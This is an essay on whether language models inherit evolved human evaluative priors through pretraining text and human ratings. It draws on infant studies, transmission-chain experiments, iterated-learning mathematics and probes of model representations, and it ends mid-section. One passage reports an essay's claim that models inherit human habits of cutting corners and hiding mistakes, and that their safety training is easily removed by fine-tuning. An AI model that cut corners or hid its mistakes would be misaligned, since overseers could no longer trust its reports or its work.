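# Whether human writing and ratings pass evolved evaluative priors on to AI systems

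## The argument and what it claims

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from training first on an enormous body of mostly human writing, and then on human judgments about which of their answers are better. The people who write and judge were born with some preferences. Babies dislike bitter tastes without being taught to, and some psychologists think they are also born with a rudimentary preference for those who help over those who hinder. If such preferences influence what adults write and how they rate things, a model that learns from the writing and the ratings might acquire them indirectly, in which case its designers would not need to build them in.

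The general name for such a leaning is an evaluative prior: a disposition, present before the relevant learning, to judge some things good or bad and to learn some values more easily than others. Natural selection produced some of these in humans (evolved evaluative priors), and people pick up others from their culture. An explicit prior is something designers supply, an assumption about values that they write into a learner's structure, objective or reward instead of leaving it to the data. In these terms the argument runs:

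1. Evolution gave humans evaluative priors.
2. Those priors shape what people write, and what they prefer when someone asks them to compare answers.
3. Training on that writing and those preferences transfers the priors to the model.
4. So explicit priors are unnecessary.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises, because it also assumes that whatever AI systems inherit is strong enough, and of the right kind, to do what designers wanted an explicit prior to do. Weak inheritance would satisfy the third premise but still leave designers with work to do.

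Whether evolved evaluations are worth inheriting is a separate question. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that natural selection discredits the values it shaped because it does not track moral truth. They conclude that anyone choosing values for an AI system has to take these arguments into account, even though they are disputed.

The word "prior" comes from Bayes' rule, which says how a learner should revise a belief in the light of data:

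P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and P(h), the prior, is the learner's credence in h before seeing the data. Suppose two learners are choosing between "sharing is good" and "sharing is foolish", and both see an observation that is three times as likely if sharing is foolish as if it is good. A learner who started with even odds now favours "foolish" by 3 to 1, while one who started at 9 to 1 for "good" still favours "good" by 3 to 1. After ten more observations of the same kind, both would favour "foolish", so a prior matters most when data are scarce.

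Every machine learner has something similar, called inductive bias, whether or not anyone intends it. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data.

### How a model learns from people

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model works through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is the only target at this stage, and nobody marks the text for truth or decency.

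The product is a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it with more of the same kind, whether that is a sermon or a threat. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers, and then people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers roughly as those people would, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In some variants, another AI system does the comparing. In others, developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

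Human evaluations can therefore enter AI systems through both writing and ratings. The amount of writing is vast, and most of it is by people who weren't writing to train AI. The ratings are far fewer, and they are of specific answers that a developer showed the raters.

An explicit prior would not reach an AI system by either route. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's work suggests what one might look like. *Social drives 1* treats the brain as having a reward function that marks pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and so on for dozens of other things. Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the social part of it, partly to provide tools for AI. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he guesses that the part concerned with compassion amounts to a few hundred lines of pseudocode, and that nobody knows what those lines are. If the inheritance argument holds,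 AI designers don't need them.

### Three things a model might inherit

"Transfers the priors" could mean several things, which bitterness can illustrate. People who dislike bitter food complain about it in reviews. A model that learns from the reviews could acquire people's judgment, so that it predicts a complaint when tea has brewed too long. It could acquire the learning bias that led people to that judgment, so that it needs only a few examples to learn that a new bitter food is bad, but many more to learn that one is good. Or it could acquire the motive that makes people refuse the tea.

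In Bayes' rule, the judgment is the belief a learner ends up with, on the left-hand side. The learning bias is the prior, P(h). The formula has no term for the motive, since a learner can have an accurate belief about what is good and not act on it.

Text mostly records judgments, and a judgment does not reveal the bias its author started with. Someone who puts the odds that sharing is good at 3 to 1 may have started at 9 to 1 and seen evidence against it, or may have started with no bias and seen evidence for it. A reader who sees only the final judgment cannot tell which. So a model could match human judgments across a huge range of cases and still disagree with humans on a new case that those judgments don't settle, because its answer there depends on its own bias.

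Which of the three the argument needs depends on what the explicit prior was for. A system that only has to tell its users what most people would think of a plan needs only the judgments. A system that acts on its own also needs the motive, or something from post-training that serves the same purpose. The learning bias becomes necessary where a system meets situations that human writing does not cover and nobody is available to rate the result. It might be unnecessary even there if the system's own inductive bias happened to extend human judgments the way humans would, but that is an extra assumption that needs its own argument. The unqualified conclusion that explicit priors are unnecessary covers all of these uses, but evidence that a model can reproduce human judgments supports only part of it.

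### What infants bring

Much of the evidence for the first premise concerns babies, because it has to come largely from people who have had little time to learn. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" and looks for three signs together: selection pressures on our ancestors would have favoured the trait, all human populations have it, and it appears early in infancy. He also warns against equating innate with unalterable. A dislike of bitterness is innate, but many adults have trained themselves out of it.

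The best-known experiment on moral evaluation is in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a second puppet pushed the climber up, and in others a third puppet pushed it down. An experimenter then let each infant reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many psychologists took this as a sign of an innate moral core. Others suspected that the infants might just have liked watching the climber bounce, an objection that Hamlin (2015) describes and answers.

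The result has not replicated well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animations from Hamlin's group and took Hamlin's advice on procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020). They also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which the preference appeared overall but was larger in studies by Hamlin's group than in those by independent laboratories.

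The largest test is ManyBabies 4, which Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and the analysis included 567 of them. In the social version of the scene, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither result differed from chance. The team, which included Hamlin, concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier work suggested, is absent, or develops later.

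That is strong evidence against the hill result, or at least against the video version of it, since ManyBabies4 did not use live puppets. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* later found a preference for helpers, using a different scene and measuring looking instead of reaching. None of these results bear on pain or bitter tastes, where nobody doubts that humans start with a leaning.

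Suppose the evolved moral prior is weak. Whatever six-month-olds prefer in puppet experiments, adults still praise helpers in print, and a model trained on adult writing will be exposed to that praise wherever it came from. The practical conclusion might therefore still hold if the first premise cited culture instead of evolution. But we would lose one reason to expect the same values from every body of text. Carruthers stresses that cultures differ widely beyond some common ground, such as norms against murder and theft, and some have sustained norms as harmful as child sacrifice. The values a model inherits would then depend a good deal on whose writing it was trained on.

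The other possibility is that the human prior lies in how infants learn and hardly at all in what they prefer at the start. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes young squirrels as attentive to acorns and suggests that beavers may get a reward signal for picking up sticks. On this account, brains with much the same learning machinery develop different skills because they attend to and are rewarded by different things. Even the case for an innate moral core was partly a claim about learning. The review *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* describes the core as lasting through life and limiting how later experience can change a person's morality, which a reaching task at six months does not test.

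Carruthers proposes more specifically that humans evolved a general mechanism for absorbing local values quickly, in which believing that something is good makes it feel good. For example, people enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive. In one experiment he cites, telling children that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" was enough to give them new attitudes to these invented groups, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things was not. If he is right, writing carries the values this mechanism produced in thousands of different communities. A model could not copy the mechanism itself from text, although it might develop a similar one for other reasons.

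### Who makes the argument

*Alignment By Default?* (2026), an essay from the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on philosophy and AI, is the clearest recent statement of the argument. It argues that learning to predict human text gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas like help and harm relate. On this view, post-training selects within that prior, so it does not have to create values from scratch.

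The essay first argues that to predict the next word in a piece of moral deliberation, a model has to represent something about how moral deliberation goes. A model can also learn from text that contains no moral philosophy. After millions of Reddit posts calling taxes dumb, it has learned that "taxes" often appears near disapproval, and what sort of reply the complaint tends to get. The essay then makes the bolder claim that, because the meaning of words depends on how people use them, a system that masters language may be unable to stay indifferent to the norms that govern its use.

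This bolder step is the least secure. The essay itself gives the main reason for doubt, which is that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not necessarily a saint. The Cosmos Institute answers that such a simulator has at least absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that a model can acquire the judgments without the motive. The essay also limits its thesis in other ways. It claims only partial alignment by default, and it says that a user can easily steer a base model into unsafe output and that further training on fairly little data can remove what post-training added. It says models "inherit all of us", including our habits of cutting corners and hiding mistakes. It also lists results that would count against the thesis, such as an AI that developers could align just as readily without any human-made data or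 human reward signals.

The essay's "normative prior" is learned during pretraining, so relative to that stage it is a posterior. It is a prior for post-training, because it is in place before that stage begins and may make some values easier to instil than others. A model could in this way acquire a learning bias from human judgments alone, though it need not be the bias humans have.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reach a similar conclusion by a different road in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. In passages that Byrnes quotes, they observe that parents can shape a child only from outside, with role models and with rewards and punishments that suit the child's "innate, evolved drives". Developers can reach inside. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," they write, and in the comments on Byrnes's post Belrose explains this as meaning that developers update the network's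 circuitry directly. On this view nobody needs evolved drives to pass through text intact, because the training process takes their place. (Byrnes objects that ratings capture the preferences of adults, which are related to innate drives but are not the same thing.)

Pope and Belrose's other main claim is that values are easy to learn. In the extracts in Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), they reason that values shared by nearly everyone in a society cannot be very complex, because children have to master them within a few years. They add that an AI that learns morality first will want to help keep itself moral as it grows more powerful.

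The inference from children is weaker than it looks. Children may learn values quickly because the values are simple, or because evolution prepared them to learn those values in particular. If evolution prepared them, their speed is weak evidence about a learner without that preparation. A language model sees vastly more words than any child hears, which may compensate for the missing preparation when it learns judgments, but it is harder to see how more text would do so for motives.

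Pope and Belrose also qualify their argument. They call the shaping of children highly imperfect, since many people are selfish when they can get away with it, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, low but worth considering. Belrose is more definite about the arguments' scope. Speaking only for herself, she says in the same comments that they do not depend on future systems resembling language models, so long as developers can optimize a system's internals directly.

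Neither line of argument shows how the evaluations got into human writing. The Cosmos Institute starts from text that already contains many of them, and Pope and Belrose use evolved drives to explain how parents raise children. To argue that AI systems inherit evolved priors in particular, one also has to show that evolution influenced what people write.

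## How evolved biases shape what people write

Evolved biases can affect what people write through memory. People forget most of what they hear and repeat only part of the rest. If a bias affects which parts they keep, those parts will gradually make up more of what people tell each other and eventually write down. Psychologists test this with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person reads a short story and writes it out from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. The researchers then check which details remain.

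### What survives retelling

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story through 92 chains of four people each. Some of its events were clearly good, some clearly bad, and some ambiguous. The bad events survived retelling better than the good ones, and people increasingly retold the ambiguous ones as bad. The researchers had expected anxiety to strengthen the effect, but it didn't.

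Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested negative, threatening and disgusting content separately. He recruited 1,080 people in the UK and ran 120 chains of three people for each type. Half the chains started from a story with the relevant detail, and half from the same story with a neutral detail instead. In the disgust story, for instance, a disease spread through a hospital either by contaminated feces in the toilets or by touch. Coders checked each retelling for nine to eleven pieces of information from the original. People passed on more of the story when it contained the negative or the threatening detail. The disgusting detail made no clear difference, perhaps because both versions of that story were about infection.

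In a second experiment, Acerbi asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories online. Only the negative detail made people more willing to share. Threat had no effect, and people who imagined posting anonymously were slightly less willing to share the disgusting version than the neutral one. Sharing a post doesn't require anyone to remember it, and Acerbi suggests that these biases may act more strongly on retelling than on sharing. If so, they may be weaker in online writing than in folklore, because people writing online often have the source open.

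Morally good content can also have an advantage when people retell stories. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, gave ten short stories to ten chains of four people. Each story had a moral and a non-moral version with the same outcome. In one, a man has to walk home in the rain because his bike has a flat tyre. In the moral version someone slashed the tyre, and in the other he had ridden over a thorn. Overall, the moral versions survived no better than the others. But the more moral goodness independent raters had seen in a story, the more of it survived, while moral badness made no difference. A second study found the same, and also found that people passed on physiologically arousing material less faithfully. The researchers think that talking about virtue may help people bond and avoid making a bad impression.

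Stories that raters associated with disgust or anger survived better than stories about gratitude, so the results are hard to explain as just a preference for nice stories. Earlier chain experiments cited in the paper also found an advantage for information about social relationships.

So adults pass on some things more than others, and the inheritance argument depends on at least that. It is harder to say whether evolution is responsible. The usual evolutionary explanation of the negativity bias is that overlooking a danger does more harm than overlooking a treat. That is plausible, but the participants were adults who had spent years in a culture full of bad news, so they could have learned the bias.

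People can also find something worth repeating without approving of it. Most people who retell a story about a slashed tyre disapprove of slashing tyres. A bias toward such stories will make people write more about wrongdoing, but the text will convey their evaluation only if they describe the wrongdoing in disapproving terms. Rules are better evidence of how people evaluate behaviour, since a rule states what people should not do and lasts only as long as they keep teaching it.

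### Manners that lasted

In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that emotion affects which norms survive, setting aside how they begin. People remember emotionally charged material better, so they are more likely to enforce and teach a norm if breaking it provokes an emotion such as disgust.

Morin (2011), in *When does psychology drive culture?*, takes his evidence from *On Good Manners for Boys*, a sixteenth-century guide by Erasmus. One group of coders used a checklist to decide whether each thing Erasmus forbade would provoke "core disgust", a part of disgust that many psychologists think varies little between cultures. A second group decided whether each rule still belonged to the manners they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not.

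The sociologist Norbert Elias thought that manners in Europe became cleaner because Europeans came to find more things repugnant. Nichols thinks that their sense of disgust stayed the same, and that rules about cleanliness accumulated because people remembered them. If he is right, a bias that hardly changes has changed the advice people write down over several centuries, which is a good example of the effect that the inheritance argument relies on.

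The study does not rule out other explanations. Many rules against disgusting acts also prevent disease, so some may have lasted because they were useful. The effect also takes time to appear. Morin doubts that Nichols would have found much if he had tested students a few years after the book came out. Erasmus was then one of the most famous writers in Europe, his guide was on its way to 130 editions, and his authority would have kept the rules unrelated to disgust in use too.

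### A chain of learners and its prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out how far a bias could reshape a culture, given enough generations of idealized learners. They were mainly interested in languages, but they suggest that the result also applies to legends, religious concepts and social norms.

In iterated learning, each learner observes what the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about what generated it, and then produces something for the next learner to observe. Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner has the same prior and revises it by Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, each learner adopts a hypothesis with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. They proved that the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis then converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

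Take two norms. Norm A is "share food with anyone who is hungry" and norm B is "share food only with relatives". Every learner starts with a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B and watches the previous person act once. People who hold A act in a way that fits A 90% of the time, and people who hold B act in a way that fits B 90% of the time. After seeing an act that fits A, a learner's probability for A is

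(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973

After an act that fits B, it is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.308

Someone who learns from a holder of A sees an act that fits A nine times out of ten, and someone who learns from a holder of B sees one only one time in ten. The chances that the next person adopts A are therefore

from A to A: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 ≈ 0.906

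from B to A: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 ≈ 0.374

The chain settles when the probability of A, call it p, is the same from one generation to the next:

p = 0.906p + 0.374(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.8, the prior. If the first person holds B, the probability that a learner holds A is 37% after one generation, 57% after two, 77% after five and almost exactly 80% after ten.

The general reason is fairly simple. Suppose the previous person holds each norm with exactly its prior probability. Then the next learner will see each kind of act exactly as often as the prior predicts. Averaged over everything the learner might see, Bayes' rule gives back the prior:

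Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h), summing over all possible data d

So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there. A chain that starts anywhere else moves toward the prior, because every learner applies the prior, while the first person's beliefs enter the chain only once.

More evidence per generation slows the chain's convergence but doesn't change where it settles. If people followed their norm 99% of the time instead of 90%, the chain would still settle at 0.8, but the remaining distance would halve about every eleven generations instead of nearly halving in each one. If people always followed their norm, nobody would have a reason to switch, and the chain would stay where it began. So even if the theorem described real societies, a society that teaches its norms carefully could be centuries away from reaching its prior.

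Griffiths and Kalish extend the result to a large population in which each learner observes a randomly chosen member, and 80% of the people end up holding A. The theorem also has some experimental support. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) ran chains in which people learned mathematical functions from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged as predicted. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which applies the theory to language models trained on their own output, reports that the chains arrived at rising straight lines within four generations, whatever function they started from. But people rarely have a stake in a function, and nobody punishes them for choosing the wrong one.

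### Where the theorem breaks

The result depends heavily on sampling. Suppose instead that each learner picks the more probable norm. The probability of A is 0.973 after an act that fits A and 0.308 after an act that fits B, so the learner always adopts the norm that the act fits. The chance of moving from A to A is then 0.9, and the chance of moving from B to A is 0.1. The chain settles at a 0.5 probability of A, as if the learners had no prior.

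A stronger prior has the opposite effect. At 0.95, a single act that fits B does not change a learner's mind, so everyone adopts A forever. A weak prior can also have a large effect if many acts fit both norms. Feeding a hungry cousin, for example, fits both, so a learner who sees only that must rely on the prior. A learner who always picks the more probable norm will then pick A even if the prior favours it by only 51 to 49.

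| How learners choose | Prior for A | Long-run share holding A |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 0.80 | 80% |
| Pick the more probable norm | 0.51 | 50% |
| Pick the more probable norm | 0.80 | 50% |
| Pick the more probable norm | 0.95 | 100% |
| Pick the more probable norm, and half of all acts fit both | 0.51 | 92% |
| Pick the more probable norm, and half of all acts fit both | 0.80 | 92% |

Which kind of learner people resemble is an open question. Griffiths and Kalish point to many experiments in which people's choices match the probabilities, as sampling would predict, but they say that researchers have not studied the matter in depth for language. (The same problem arises when researchers use such chains to measure a language model's own priors, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do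 Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that a model that does not sample can lead to a "false prior".)

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same prior. Suppose that half the learners have a prior of 0.8 for A and half have a prior of 0.2, and that they follow one another in random order. Even if they all sample, the chain settles at 50%. It would also settle there if every learner had a prior of 0.5, so an observer could easily miss that the learners have opposing biases.

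In the basic model, learners get all their evidence from other people's behaviour, but real norms also have consequences that people can see for themselves. Suppose that every learner in a place where food is scarce notices something that is three times as likely if B is the better norm than if A is. That reduces the prior odds for A from 4:1 to 4:3, and the chain settles at about 57% for A. People with the same prior in a richer place would still settle at 80%. The two groups would write different things about strangers solely because their surroundings differ.

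Finally, some people reach many more learners than others. In the version for a large population, Griffiths and Kalish assume that people are equally influential whichever hypothesis they hold, and they warn that selection could easily upset the result. If holders of B run the schools and reach twice as many learners as holders of A, the share holding A falls from 80% to about 61%.

### Power, fashion and very long chains

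Morin's work is mostly about this last problem. He argues that universal psychology shapes a tradition most when the tradition passes through many people, each of whom can reach only a small share of the others. Individual tastes and local fashions vary, so their effects cancel out, while a preference that nearly everyone shares has a consistent effect and can eventually prevail even if it is weak. Laboratory transmission chains rarely have more than 100 links, so he thinks they make temporary local influences look more important than they are over centuries.

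His best example of a local influence is the parish of Warbleton in Sussex. Between 1570 and 1630, parents there gave 43% of newborns names with a religious message, such as Kill-Sin and Fight-The-Good-Fight-Of-Faith. The minister had set the example with his own children, Much-Mercye, Sin-denie, Increased and Fear-not. But the minister had no influence over the rest of England, and in East Anglia fewer than 4% of Puritan children received such a name. Many of the names were unwieldy and easy to mock, and because these drawbacks were the same everywhere, they mattered more as the number of parents grew.

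In many countries, children play a form of tag in which a touch passes on an imaginary contamination, such as "cooties" in the United States. They learn it almost entirely from other children. If the players are between six and twelve years old, the whole group turns over every six years, so a game that lasts sixty years has to appeal to ten successive groups of children. Morin thinks children's rhymes and games are so catchy because boring ones don't survive this turnover.

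Institutions can keep much less intuitive ideas alive. The Kwaio of the Solomon Islands believed for perhaps two thousand years in ancestral spirits who watch people and punish misdeeds. They passed the belief on through tiny, scattered settlements, where a complicated doctrine would have had little chance of surviving. Most islanders have since become Christians, although the Trinity is much harder to grasp than a watchful ancestor. Missionaries could teach hundreds of people at a time, and their institutions preserved what listeners forgot.

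Prestige on its own may be less powerful than Morin's examples suggest, at least for stories. Stubbersfield's (2022) review cites an experiment in which the prestige of the source affected how stories were transmitted less than social, threatening or negative content did. But missionaries also have schools and churches, which can repeat a message for decades, and no laboratory transmission chain includes anything like that.

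This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find human nature in a large body of text. Morin lists writing, libraries and mass printing among the technologies that let one person reach a huge audience directly. A reader today can learn Erasmus's rules from his own text, so even the forgettable ones survive without each generation having to remember them and pass them on. We should therefore expect written culture to contain the most material that authority has preserved and psychology alone would have filtered out.

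### What a corpus reveals about its authors

The share of texts that endorse a norm does not determine the writers' prior, even when the texts faithfully reflect what people think. Suppose 80% of the texts in a corpus endorse norm A. If the writers sampled norms in proportion to their probability, their prior for A might have been 0.8. If they always picked the more probable norm, it could have been anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, in a world where about 23% of acts fit both norms. The same 80% could also arise if they sampled with no prior preference, but holders of A reached nearly eight times as many learners as holders of B did.

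Knowing who had learned from whom would help the researcher a little. The population without a leaning would be easy to recognize, because its learners would switch from A to B as often as from B to A (18% of the time in both cases). The other two populations would still be hard to tell apart. Among the samplers, 9% of those who learn from a holder of A switch to B, and 37% of those who learn from a holder of B switch to A. Among those who pick the more probable norm, the figures are 8% and 31%. So two populations could behave almost identically for centuries even though one had a strong prior and the other had hardly any.

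Even if researchers recovered the prior, they would not know whether evolution had produced it. Griffiths and Kalish stress that the prior in their model includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, such as the limits of working memory and what the learner already knows about other subjects. A bias people acquired from their culture would work the same way.

Comparing societies is more informative. If the same norm appears in societies with separate histories and different rulers, local authority probably doesn't explain it. If those societies also differ in climate and wealth, the environment probably doesn't either. A shared prior is then more likely, though norms against murder may be common because no society can do without them. Contamination games, in which children pretend to infect each other, are a better case because they have no obvious use. Children in Madagascar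 pretended to pass on leprosy, children in Britain pretended to pass on the made-up "Lurgi", and similar games exist in India and Japan. Morin thinks the games plausibly appeal to a widespread fear of contamination, although psychologists disagree about whether that fear has more to do with disgust or with social rank. Children pass these games on by word of mouth, so descriptions of them probably make up a very small part of any corpus.

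## What a model picks up by predicting text

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Information about what writers approve of helps predict their words, so pretraining tends to produce a model that represents it, even though the developers are not trying to recover the writers' priors.

Suppose half the restaurant reviews in a corpus are favourable and half are not, and many of them contain a sentence that starts "I will". In the favourable reviews, the next word is "definitely" 80% of the time and "never" 20% of the time (as in "I will never forget that duck"). In the unfavourable reviews it is the other way round. Training penalizes a model by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that ignores the reviewer's opinion can do no better than 50% for each word, which costs it 1 bit every time.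 A model that keeps track of the opinion pays, on average,

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

The improvement in prediction is small, but similar improvements occur wherever a writer's approval affects the next word, and they add up over a large corpus.

Correctly predicting that a miser will sneer at a charity reduces a model's prediction error as much as correctly predicting that a nun will praise it. Training therefore rewards learning who approves of what, whether or not they are right. When the text contains no clues to the writer's opinions, the best guess is what most writers in the corpus would think, so a widespread human evaluation can become the model's default.

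### Flowers and insects

Researchers found evaluations of this kind in much simpler systems than today's models. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. The embeddings came from GloVe, a program that puts two words close together if they tend to occur near the same other words. GloVe had processed 840 billion tokens of web text and gave each word 300 numbers.

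Psychologists measure people's automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they pair words on a screen. People are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. Embeddings have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between two words, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a word w with pleasantness is then

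s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the pleasant words) − (mean cosine of w with the unpleasant words)

and the effect size is

d = (mean s of the flowers − mean s of the insects) / (standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects)

In an example with invented numbers, s is 0.20 for "rose", 0.14 for "daisy", −0.06 for "moth" and −0.10 for "ant". The flowers average 0.17 and the insects −0.08, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.147, so d is about 1.7.

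The real test used 25 flowers, 25 insects and 25 words of each attribute, such as "caress" and "vomit". To check that the result wasn't luck, the researchers calculated how often a random division of the 50 flower and insect words into two groups would produce a difference as large. The answer was less than once in ten million. They ran the same test on other pairs, and in each of these the first group was closer to the pleasant words:

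| Comparison | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 |

One column measures variation among people and the other measures variation among words, so the two are not directly comparable. The test is also purely relative. If we add 0.11 to all four scores in the invented example, "moth" and "ant" end up slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but d is still 1.7. This is one reason *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a version of the test with several levels in place of a single effect size.

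The inheritance argument predicts the flower result. The psychologists who devised the human test considered the preference for flowers over insects nearly universal, and GloVe learned it from text alone. But the names produced an effect of about the same size, and people can't have evolved a preference between the names Brett and Jamal. They may have evolved a readiness to prefer their own group, with culture deciding what the groups are. So the strength of an association in text doesn't show whether it evolved.

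Caliskan and colleagues propose that people pick up prejudices simply by learning their language. They offer this as a hypothesis to rule out before accepting more complicated ones. If it is true, the agreement between people and text partly reflects text's influence on people, as well as people's influence on text.

### A direction for right and wrong

Word embeddings represent one word at a time, so "killing" has the same representation in "killing time" and "killing people". Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022), in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases*, looked for moral judgments of whole phrases in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and recorded the list of numbers the model produced to represent each question. They then used principal component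 analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This direction accounted for about 26% of the variation and seemed to run from wrong to right.

The moral score of any other phrase is its position along this direction, rescaled so that "killing people" scores −1. "Killing time" scores 0.4. Schramowski and colleagues compared the scores with yes-or-no answers from 29 participants in a controlled study and 234 people online, and found correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. But "helping old people" scored only 0.1, although nearly everyone approved of it, and "eating meat" scored −0.6, although most of the online participants had no objection.

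The result depended on the researchers' choice of verbs and model. They chose verbs that earlier work had identified as clearly good, clearly bad or in between. When they used random verbs instead, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best. They also used a version of BERT with extra training on comparing sentences, which matters a lot. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023) tried the method on an ordinary English model without this training, averaging its token representations, and the correlation was −0.13. This added training involved no moral labels, so the judgments probably came from pretraining, but they were hard to extract without the extra training.

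### Good and bad as the main dimension

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard, fast–slow and beautiful–ugly. They found that three dimensions could account for most of the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three appeared in many countries, and some researchers think they may be universal. If so, they are a good place to look for an evaluation that every human corpus would contain.

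Two recent studies looked for these dimensions inside language models. Both used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, giving each word about 24 ratings on each scale. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the table of numbers that a model initially uses to represent tokens. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, examined layers nearer the middle, where the model has combined information from the whole prompt.

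In the later study, they gave the model four short prompts about each word, such as "Tell me about army", and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. To find the direction for a scale, they did the same for ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and took the average difference:

direction = (1/10) × Σ (activations for the positive word − activations for the negative word)

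The position of "army" along this direction corresponds to a human rating. Repeating this for every word and scale produces a table of the same shape as the survey's, and principal component analysis can then find the main dimensions of both tables.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Main models | Gemma 3 (1, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion) |
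| Correlation with human ratings, by scale | 0.3 to 0.7 | Just over 0.3 to just over 0.8 |
| First dimension | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| Second dimension | "Vibrancy" instead of potency | Matches the human one less well |

The second dimension differs between models and people. For people, it ran from words like "lazy" and "soft" to words like "sword" and "army", while in all three Gemma models it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". So these models seem to have picked up the difference between good and bad more faithfully than the difference between strong and weak.

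Part of the agreement on evaluation may come from the choice of scales. Many of them have an obviously better end (kind–cruel, wise–foolish, healthy–sick), which makes evaluation more likely to come first in any coherent data. The individual correlations don't have this problem. Neither study isolates pretraining, since the Gemma models had already had post-training. The survey also covered only one country.

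The directions affect the models' answers. When Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a model's representation of a word toward "beautiful", the model's judgments of that word on other scales also shifted. The shifts were larger on scales whose directions were closer to that of "beautiful". For example, shifting "piano" toward "beautiful" can also make a model rate it as softer. The effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, which was harder to shift on any scale.

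### Moral labels without human help

Base models are poor at answering moral questions directly, partly because nobody has trained them to answer questions at all. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) get around this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with a pile of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and no correct answers. It labels a few of them true or false at random. Then it repeatedly proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and computes a score for the whole set:

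score = Σ log P(label of a claim | the claim and all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

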